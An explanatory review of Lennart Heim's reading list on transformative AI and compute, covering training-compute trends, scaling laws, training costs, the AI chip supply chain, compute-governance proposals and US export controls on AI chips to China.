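# Lennart Heim's reading list "Transformative AI and Compute"

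## Heim's 2021 posts and where the reading list came from

*Transformative AI and Compute Reading list* (2023) is a 21-page annotated guide to readings on why computing power matters for progress in artificial intelligence, who produces it, and how governments or companies might use it to steer the technology. Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, keeps it as a public Google Doc, and Konstantin Pilz helped him with many of the summaries. Frederik Berg posted the list's entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 4 September 2023 with Heim's agreement. Heim's own sequence of posts under the same title, a summary and four parts, dates from 2021. Much of the older material in the list comes from the reading he did for those posts.

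Heim uses "transformative AI" as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy does, to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The list starts from the possibility that AI will advance a long way this century, that people may struggle to control capable systems, and that malicious actors may misuse them. Heim thinks computing power may be one of the most promising places to intervene.

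### Compute, training and inference

In this literature, "compute" means computing power, either as an amount of calculation or as the chips that perform it. Amounts are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. In part 1 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim (2021) compares a count of operations to a distance, which takes more or less time to cover depending on the vehicle. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, but the abbreviations for amount and speed look almost alike. The posts use FLOPs for an amount and FLOPS or FLOPs/s for a speed. A newcomer to the field, commenting on part 1 on LessWrong, a forum with a large readership in AI safety, said the notation had been confusing at first. For a sense of scale, Heim estimates in part 4 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020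 language model, took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights to correct its errors. Inference is the use of the trained network, such as when a voice assistant answers a question. Training a model takes far more compute than using it once, but people use popular models many times, and according to Heim's list, inference accounts for most machine-learning compute. In the 2021 posts, the compute "used" by a system includes only the final training run. Developers usually make many trial runs first, so the figure is a better guide to what a model can do than to what it cost to develop.

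The gap between training and inference also makes it harder to control AI through chips, because someone who steals a trained model can run it with far less hardware than its makers needed to train it. Heim raised this problem in part 1.

### A summer's research

Heim wrote the sequence as a summer fellow of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, puts the work at roughly 300 hours. His mentors were Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant, whom he credits with turning his interest towards AI hardware. Heim had a background in electrical engineering and had researched how to run machine learning on devices with few resources. He was more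 confident in his views on hardware than in his reading of what the trends meant for AI timelines. He also described the project as a test of his interest in the topic and fit for it, and admitted that it had turned out broad when he might have picked one narrow question.

Part 1 appeared with the summary on 23 September 2021. It models a computer as logic, memory and interconnect. Logic carries out the operations, memory holds the data and results, and the interconnect moves data between them. A faster logic unit does not help if the interconnect cannot supply data fast enough, and in modern computers the logic often has to wait for data. In part 4, Heim explains that ten processors each rated at 10 trillion operations per second together deliver less than 100 trillion, because they have to exchange data and no real workload divides perfectly among them.

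The rest of part 1 is about how far compute explains progress in AI. Heim relies on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He also cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated how much less progress there would have been if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 over the previous decade, instead of the actual factor of 20. The median answer was 50% less. This estimate is expert intuition, not measurement, and Heim acknowledges that the relative weight of compute, data and algorithms is unclear.

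Forecasting is the subject of part 2, published on 1 October. Heim (2021), in part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, works from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who estimated when someone could afford enough compute to train a transformative model. The quantity of interest is effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and it is a product of three terms:

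effective compute in a given year = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run × gain from better algorithms

The last term accounts for improvements in methods. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, each FLOP in effect does as much as two did before. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every 16 months.

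Heim set algorithms aside and focused on price and spending. His main point was that bigger budgets did not fully explain why the compute used in AI training had grown much faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI developers had also switched from general-purpose processors to graphics chips (GPUs), whose many parallel units suit neural networks. The distinction matters because budgets are limited, so growth from better chips can last longer than growth from spending. Cotra set the limit at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, while Heim put the most expensive training run in a published paper at about $1 million. He could not say how much of the growth came from each source, and part 2 offers no forecast of his own.

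Part 4, an appendix dated 28 November, marks that question with a star for importance. Heim introduced the questions there as "not a research agenda or anything close to it", and some are only a line long, such as whether AI could speed up the design of AI chips or whether somebody could switch hardware off remotely. He also put the questions in a Google Doc so that readers could comment on single items, and later used a Google Doc for the reading list too.

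### The 6.2-month estimate

Most of the sequence reviews other people's work. The main new result, in part 1, is an update of *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Heim worked with Jaime Sevilla and others who were building a public dataset of AI systems. The dataset held 57 systems from 1957 to 2021, and Heim found that training compute doubled every 6.2 months among the 45 from 2012 or later.

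Doubling times of 3.4 and 6.2 months lead to very different growth over a few years. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*) in *n* months. At 3.4 months, that is about 11.5-fold in one year and roughly 1,500-fold in three. At 6.2 months, it is about 3.8-fold in one year and 56-fold in three.

| Systems counted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
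|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's analysis, from 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| Heim's dataset, 2012 to December 2017 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Heim's dataset, 2012 to mid-2021, without outliers | 6.2 months | 3.8-fold | about 56-fold |
| Heim's dataset, 2012 to mid-2021, with outliers | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 35-fold |

Michael Aird, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, questioned the figure in a comment under Heim's summary. He asked what the sample size referred to, and why it covered systems back to 1957 when the finding was about the years since 2012. He also asked why the result differed so much from OpenAI's, and whether growth had slowed after 2018, OpenAI had made a mistake, or older systems were lowering the average. Heim answered the next day that each unit was one AI system, a row in the dataset, and added the count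 for the shorter period. He found the difference from OpenAI's figure hard to explain. He did not think OpenAI had misread anything, and guessed that the difference came from a mixture of different inclusion criteria and a real slowdown.

Older systems cannot be the cause, since the 6.2-month figure covers only the period from 2012. Over OpenAI's own period, Heim's dataset gives 3.6 months, close to the original. The change therefore comes from the 28 systems released afterwards, and only three systems in the whole dataset (AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3) had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, the largest in OpenAI's analysis. These figures don't show whether growth slowed or the sample changed. OpenAI's selection rule favours steep trends because, as a commenter on part 1 pointed out, it picked systems that used a lot of compute for their time, whereas Heim's dataset included any that were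 important, much cited or record-breaking.

The same commenter asked about outliers, models deliberately built to need little compute. Heim replied that the 6.2-month doubling time left them out, and that including them made it about 7 months. Leaving them out is awkward, because in part 1 he had written of efficient models that "ignoring them cannot be the answer". The estimate was also fragile, since including just one or two systems cut three-year growth from 56-fold to 35-fold. Heim did warn that the dataset was incomplete and that most of its compute numbers were guesses. The estimate was good enough to make a continued doubling every 3.4 months look doubtful, but not much more precise than that. He and his collaborators published a fuller analysis in 2022.

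### The 2021 case for governing compute

Part 3 of *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021), a short post dated 14 October, contains the argument behind much of the later list. Heim argues that compute is easier to govern than other inputs to AI, such as talent, ideas and data, for three reasons. First, it takes up physical space. Supercomputer centres the size of a football field are normal, a few cloud companies own much of the capacity, and at the time Google rented out its leading AI chips rather than selling them. Second, these centres need massive amounts of energy, and of water for cooling. Third, the supply chain for chips is highly concentrated, so a regulator would have few firms to watch.

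These are reasons why an authority could find and count compute, but they don't establish what it should do. Heim's answer was to keep compute from less cautious developers. He reported more agreement on that aim than on any other intermediate goal in AI governance, though none on concrete policies. He based this on thin evidence, his initial research and conversations with people in the field. Part 1 gives a better reason to focus on access. Developers can in principle make data less biased or design algorithms to follow human intentions, but compute varies only in quantity. Heim's best guess was that compute could not make a system safe. Control over access to it is a way to decide who builds the most capable systems.

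In a footnote, Heim called it "reasonable and somewhat likely" that states would tighten export restrictions on AI hardware within the next decades, perhaps legally classing it as a weapon. The United States imposed broad export controls on AI chips a year later.

The list restates the case in more abstract terms. Compute is quantifiable, rivalrous (a chip busy with one job is not free for another) and excludable (its owner can refuse access), and its supply chain is concentrated. The list's note on part 3 still mentions space and energy, and includes the claim that restrictions on compute are easier to enforce than restrictions on data or algorithms.

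### From the sequence to the list

The sequence got modest scores on the EA Forum, with about 65 points for the summary, 48 for part 1 and 19 for part 4. On LessWrong, a reader named Gunnar was slightly disappointed by part 1 because he saw it as a recap with little new in it. Heim agreed that it was "more of a recap and introduction" and said the updated compute trend was probably its newest insight, which Gunnar agreed was valuable. The criticism was fair for a piece of research, but the 300 hours Heim spent finding and sorting other people's work were good preparation for a reading list.

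The bibliographies support this, since 15 of the summary's 32 references reappear in the list. They include OpenAI's *AI and Compute* and the critical replies to it by Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, Cotra's draft report, two papers by Saif Khan on AI chips and their supply chain, and the dataset itself. For one of the 15, OpenAI's work on algorithmic efficiency, the list has a blog post, whereas the sequence cited the paper. The 17 that were dropped include technical references such as a Microsoft manual page, but also *The Bitter Lesson*, which is surprising given how much part 1 emphasized it.

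Only a small part of the list comes from the 2021 posts, since it has well over a hundred entries and a large share of them date from 2022 or 2023. Heim also links to parts 2, 3 and 4 of his own four-part series, but not to part 1. Part 2 appears under forecasting and part 3 under the motivation for compute governance, while a remark that hardware benchmarks come with caveats links to the section on metrics in part 4. For compute trends, the list links to the 2022 analysis by Sevilla, Heim and others, and to a companion post that compares it with OpenAI's.

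## The readings on AI progress and forecasting, and how their numbers have held up

Parts 1 and 4 of the list both depend on the claim that training compute is a good guide to what AI systems can do. Part 1 covers compute as an input to AI, and part 4 covers attempts to forecast transformative AI from it. Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad* (2020) names the inputs as data, algorithms and computing power, and a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett ranks them. In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim quotes Barnett's view that compute is "ultimately the most important driver of progress in AI". The choice of readings leans towards people who agree. Many come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that Jaime Sevilla directs, and Heim co-wrote several. Most of the doubts are in part 4, in readings about how long anyone can pay for the growth in compute.

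### Three eras of training compute

Heim's 6.2-month estimate was based on 45 systems. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute, where a constant slope means a constant doubling time.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range | Growth in one year |
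|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5-fold |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16, large scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3-fold |

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law. Growth sped up when deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, became popular. A third trend began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, when a few large companies started training models with far more compute than those on the main trend.

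This split helps to explain why earlier estimates disagreed so much. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months came from 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov added seven later ones and got a doubling time of more than two years, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI and Lyzhov had each fitted one line to a small sample that mixed ordinary and exceptional systems. The weak point of the new analysis is the large-scale trend. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off, and they acknowledged that the trend's slower growth might be noise.

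The trend in training compute has probably held. In April 2024 Sevilla said that it had, with compute for the most capable models still growing about fourfold a year, or doubling every six months (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). GPT-4 fits this fairly well. It was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. That is at least 28 times Heim's figure for GPT-3, which was released 33 months earlier, so compute doubled at least every seven months. Compute figures for recent models are less certain than those for older ones because leading developers have stopped publishing how much they use.

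### Model size against data

Scaling laws describe how much models improve with extra compute. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew, but with diminishing returns. If data is plentiful, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%.

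A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

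At a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a budget 100 times larger calls for a model about 29 times larger but only 3.5 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

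Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and reached a different answer. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes at each. For each budget, the loss fell and then rose as the models got larger, and the size with the lowest loss was the best for that budget. All three methods suggested that model size and training data should grow about equally, so a budget 100 times larger calls for roughly ten times as much of each.

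They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, which should shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, however much data they were studying. A loss measured partway through a long schedule is worse than the same model would have reached on a schedule that ended there. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

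DeepMind then tested the new rule on a large model, Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Training FLOP by the rule above | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
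| FLOP to process one token in use | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

By this rule Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, but the rule is approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP and treat the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is only one comparison at this scale, and Chinchilla also had a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found some of the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. The third method's interval for the model-size exponent, for example, runs from 0.454 to 0.455. The other two methods give wider intervals around one half, so the case for increasing model size and training data roughly equally doesn't depend on the faulty third method.

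These results made model size less important, not compute, so Heim's description of them as "a major update toward compute being relatively less important", in his note on the 2022 post *Chinchilla's Wild Implications*, is misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that optimally training a model as large as GPT-3 would take 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over ten times what GPT-3 used, and 3.7 trillion tokens. A trillion-parameter model would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens. Processing more data also takes more compute, so the two inputs are complementary.

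The second half of the note, that data could become the bottleneck, was better founded. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, estimates that natural text will run out around 2029. Heim told Meyer that developers could get around a shortage by training on other kinds of data or on the same data several times.

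### From training to inference

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best model for a given training budget, but a company with many users also has to pay for inference. Inference takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, so it uses more compute than training once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, or 4.2 trillion tokens for Chinchilla. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

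The short inference section of Heim's list supports the claim that most machine-learning compute goes to inference with estimates of 60% from Google, 80 to 90% from Nvidia and 90% from Amazon's cloud business. These figures cover many kinds of machine learning and don't describe the budget of a leading AI developer. In *Measurable*, a comment on the news site LWN, excors (2026) relays reports that Anthropic expected to spend $12 billion on training in 2026 and $7 billion on inference for paying users. This evidence is second-hand and the inference figure leaves out free users, but it suggests that training can still cost such a company more than inference.

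Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Producing these attempts is inference, even though it happens during training, so an estimate that applies the six-operations rule only to the text in the original dataset leaves out this compute. The finished model can also reason at length before it answers, so users can get better answers by using more inference.

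Two of the list's 2023 readings have become more relevant as a result. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, examines how far extra compute for running a model can replace compute for training it. A paper by Tom Davidson and others covers ways to improve finished models with little extra compute, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of data. Heim writes that fine-tuning can improve performance by up to 20 times on some benchmarks for under 1% of the training compute. In the paper, the multiple is how much more training compute would have given the same improvement, not how much the score rose. Training compute alone is therefore a poorer guide to capability than it was when Sevilla and colleagues published their trends.

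### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues study what happens as training gets cheaper. They describe it with two functions:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

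The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level with the same money, so those who spend the most are still the first to discover new capabilities. In the paper, their lead grows because the largest companies keep increasing their budgets and keep some of their advances to themselves. Efficiency alone does not necessarily widen it. The lead can shrink when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget adds almost nothing.

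More recent evidence supports both sides of this. Trask's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that the cost of language models was falling tenfold a year, and the shock in financial markets when the Chinese company DeepSeek sharply cut its compute needs. On the other side, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a statement from Anthropic in November 2026 about its "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same compute. Anthropic considers them hard for competitors to replicate and expects Claude, its own model, to discover more. If Anthropic is right, some of the gains will spread slowly.

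The access effect is a serious problem for anyone who wants to control AI through chips. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Rob Wiblin told Heim he did not believe that controlling chips would be anywhere near sufficient. He thought that, on current trends, people would be able to train really dangerous models at home in about ten years. He asked when somebody could train GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of roughly $100 million.

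Heim estimated on the spot that a thousandfold fall in cost would take seven to eight years. Algorithms halved the compute needed every year, and hardware halved the price of compute every two years. Together that makes one and a half halvings a year, and a thousandfold fall takes about ten halvings. He thought the real wait would be longer because the rate for algorithms came from computer vision and might not apply to language models, companies were becoming more secretive, and chip memory was improving more slowly than chip speed. Wiblin answered that with exponential trends, even a fourfold error adds only a year or two. Many more organisations could also afford $1 million or $10 million.

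Events have mostly supported Wiblin. At Heim's rates, $10 million would have been enough in 2025, a little over two years after the interview. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024 and stronger than the original GPT-4, cost about $5.6 million in chip time. Heim believed that the $100 million for GPT-4 covered its whole development, so comparing the two figures overstates the fall in cost, but the cost has clearly fallen.

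Heim claimed only that compute governance would delay the spread of a capability. He said "it buys us a couple of more years", and that the largest developers would have better systems by the time others caught up. Governments could regulate those developers and use their models for defence. This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where a stronger model may find weaknesses before an attacker does, but less convincing for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

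### Forecasts and what training costs

Cotra's draft report on AI timelines is the main reading on forecasting. She uses "biological anchors" to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model. The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is that of all nervous systems over evolution. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), the lowest is 10²⁴ FLOP, while the evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹. GPT-4 used at least ten times the lower figure and did not change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so that anchor is too low in its simplest form. Cotra had already adjusted it upwards and given it little weight. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, but part 4 of the list links only to the original report.

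The readings on limits are about whether anybody can afford such amounts. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Neil Thompson and others, concluded that progress was becoming infeasible because its compute needs were growing faster than hardware was improving. Heim doesn't "agree with their exact numbers and how they draw the comparison", but he accepts the main message. The claim about compute needs has held up well, though companies kept going by spending more, and better methods have made projections from compute alone look pessimistic. In an example from CSET's *Scaling AI*, a billion-dollar version of a model would reach a pass rate of only about 80% on a test, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. The record was already higher, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

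Heim criticizes CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser that shares its main title with OpenAI's analysis, for using the outdated 3.4-month doubling time and for assuming constant computing costs. The second criticism is not quite right, because compute per dollar doubles every four years in the report's main projection, and constant cost is only one end of the range around it. The doubling time matters much more. At 3.4 months, costs rise almost tenfold a year in the main projection, and still about eightfold if compute per dollar doubles every two years. Meyer reports Sevilla's figures as compute growing fourfold and efficiency 1.3-fold a year, so costs triple each year. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to become unaffordable before the end of the decade, and the slower rate delays that by several years.

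On the cost of training, the list includes Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023). The report also helps show how much of the growth in compute came from better hardware and how much from higher spending, which Heim could not determine in 2021. Compute grew by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and compute per dollar grew by 0.12. Measured in orders of magnitude, cheaper hardware therefore explains only about a sixth of the growth, and higher spending explains most of the rest.

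According to Heim's note, Cottier found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about tenfold every two years, but that was the result for all 124 systems in the dataset. For the large-scale systems, Cottier found growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold every two years, though a few early and very expensive systems such as AlphaGo Zero made the later growth look slow. A year later, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues revisited the question in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They estimate that the most compute-intensive models have become 2.4 times more expensive each year since 2016, or nearly six times every two years, and expect the largest runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Their growth rate is the better one to use because it covers the largest runs, which Heim's note was about, and includes energy as well as hardware.

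In his 2023 post *This can't go on(?)*, Heim extrapolated the trend and warned, in Meyer's summary, that the hardware for one training run could in theory cost more than the entire GDP of the United States by around the mid-2030s. This agrees with Cottier's first report, in which a simple extrapolation reaches 1% of GDP, or $233 billion, in 2032. If costs grow tenfold every two years, they reach all of GDP four years later. Heim does not expect anyone to spend such sums. Even for 1% of GDP, he told Meyer, "the capabilities need to be quite good". Cottier expected growth to slow, so his own best guess for reaching $233 billion was 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027 and costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, they will reach $233 billion in about 2033.

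A data centre costs much more than a single training run, though people often confuse the two. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a $100 billion project, but a company uses a data centre for years, for many training runs and for inference. Cottier's first report spreads the price of the chips over two years. On that basis a three-month run on $10 billion worth of chips costs $1.25 billion, an eighth of their price. A company's yearly training budget also differs from the cost of one run, since it includes experiments and failed runs. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, said there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. The $12 billion in the report that excors relays was for all of Anthropic's training in 2026, so a single $10 billion run in 2025 would have been far beyond its means.

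*Slowdown After 2028* makes an argument similar to Heim's, but with an earlier date. Its author expects that funding can't sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, the author expects the next increase as large as this decade's to take until around 2050.

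## The readings on chips and governing compute, and what policy has done since

Part 2 of the list turns from the demand for compute to its supply. Two CSET reports by Saif Khan and colleagues are the best place to start. *AI Chips* (2020) explains why developers need AI chips, which run machine-learning work ten to a thousand times as fast as general-purpose processors because they do many operations in parallel and reach their memory faster. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) goes through the industry stage by stage. According to the report, the United States and its partners, including Taiwan, contribute over 90% of the value and China contributes 6%.

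### Who makes AI chips

Making an AI chip involves several companies. Nvidia designs most of them but owns no factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. For the finest layers, TSMC needs machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon.

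Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), which Heim lists with the books in part 5, tells the history behind this arrangement. A short subsection on Taiwan includes a report from the research organisation RAND that calls on the United States to depend less on the island. The concentration gives governments a lever over AI, but it also puts them at risk, since a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

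Finished chips go to data centres, the subject of *Compute at Scale* (2023) by Pilz and Heim. They estimate that only around 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Outside China, three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the business of renting out computing power, and most AI developers either rent from them or belong to them.

Nobody had a good count of who owned all this hardware. Next to Vipul Naik's 2014 findings on the world's distribution of computation, Heim noted that he "would be interested in an updated investigation of this". He later co-wrote one with Pilz, Sanders and Rahman. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. The United States had about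 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. The paper is narrower in scope than Naik's work because it leaves out ordinary computers, and its dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The true national shares could be quite different if secrecy keeps more of one country's capacity out of the dataset than another's.

### The case for governing compute, restated

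The list gives four properties of compute: it is quantifiable, rivalrous, excludable and concentrated in supply. Sastry and colleagues, whose paper is now first among the list's general readings, treat rivalry as part of excludability and add detectability. Compute is detectable because of the space and energy it needs, which were also part of Heim's 2021 argument. The paper's example is an Amazon cluster with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

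They then compare compute with the other things that go into a model, and with the model itself.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

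These ratings are judgements, and the score for detectability looks generous. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether its computers are training an AI model, and most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose hardware. The bottom row matters most for the paper's argument, because a stolen or published model runs on few chips and a regulator may never find every copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on AI use would not be enough against the worst risks, and that governments also need some control over development, where compute is the easiest input to follow.

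They describe three ways a government could use that control. Visibility means knowing who builds and runs large systems, for example through reports from cloud companies or an international registry of chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute, and so which projects go ahead. A government could subsidise defensive research, or hold a large reserve of compute and release it to adjust the pace of progress. Enforcement means acting against those who break the rules. The most drastic idea is a digital "start switch" that would let a risky training run begin only when several parties sign, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons.

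The paper acknowledges that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and that a regulator's records would attract spies. Central control over compute could also help companies capture their regulator or help an authoritarian government stay in power. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in their summary *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, note that several of the paper's 19 authors work at OpenAI and call suspicion on that account "healthy".

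Compute governance may also fail because dangerous capabilities need less compute as algorithms and chips improve, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to protect ordinary users. This exemption is sensible, but it means compute governance will miss small dangerous models.

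### Export controls

On 7 October 2022, the United States banned sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted exports of the tools China would need to make its own. Heim had foreseen such export limits in 2021. (His note in the list dates the US controls to September, under a heading that says October.) He wanted to keep compute from less cautious developers, while the government wanted to slow a rival's technology, especially its military technology.

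The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections. In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection test, so the rule covered those chips too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had been able to sell to China until the rule changed.

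Critics thought the controls would push China into building its own chip industry, and pointed to the advanced processor that Huawei put in its phones in 2023. Others replied that China had been working towards independence in chips long before 2022. Both may be right. Judging by its policy in 2026, the Chinese government now seems to value its own chip industry more than access to better American chips.

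US policy on AI chip sales to China has changed direction repeatedly. The Trump administration halted exports in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year it approved sales of a version of the more powerful H200. These chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

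In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The Chinese government was also holding them back. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its US licence, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

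Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt or say whether it would be permanent. As of early December 2026, the United States permits some sales that Nvidia is not making.

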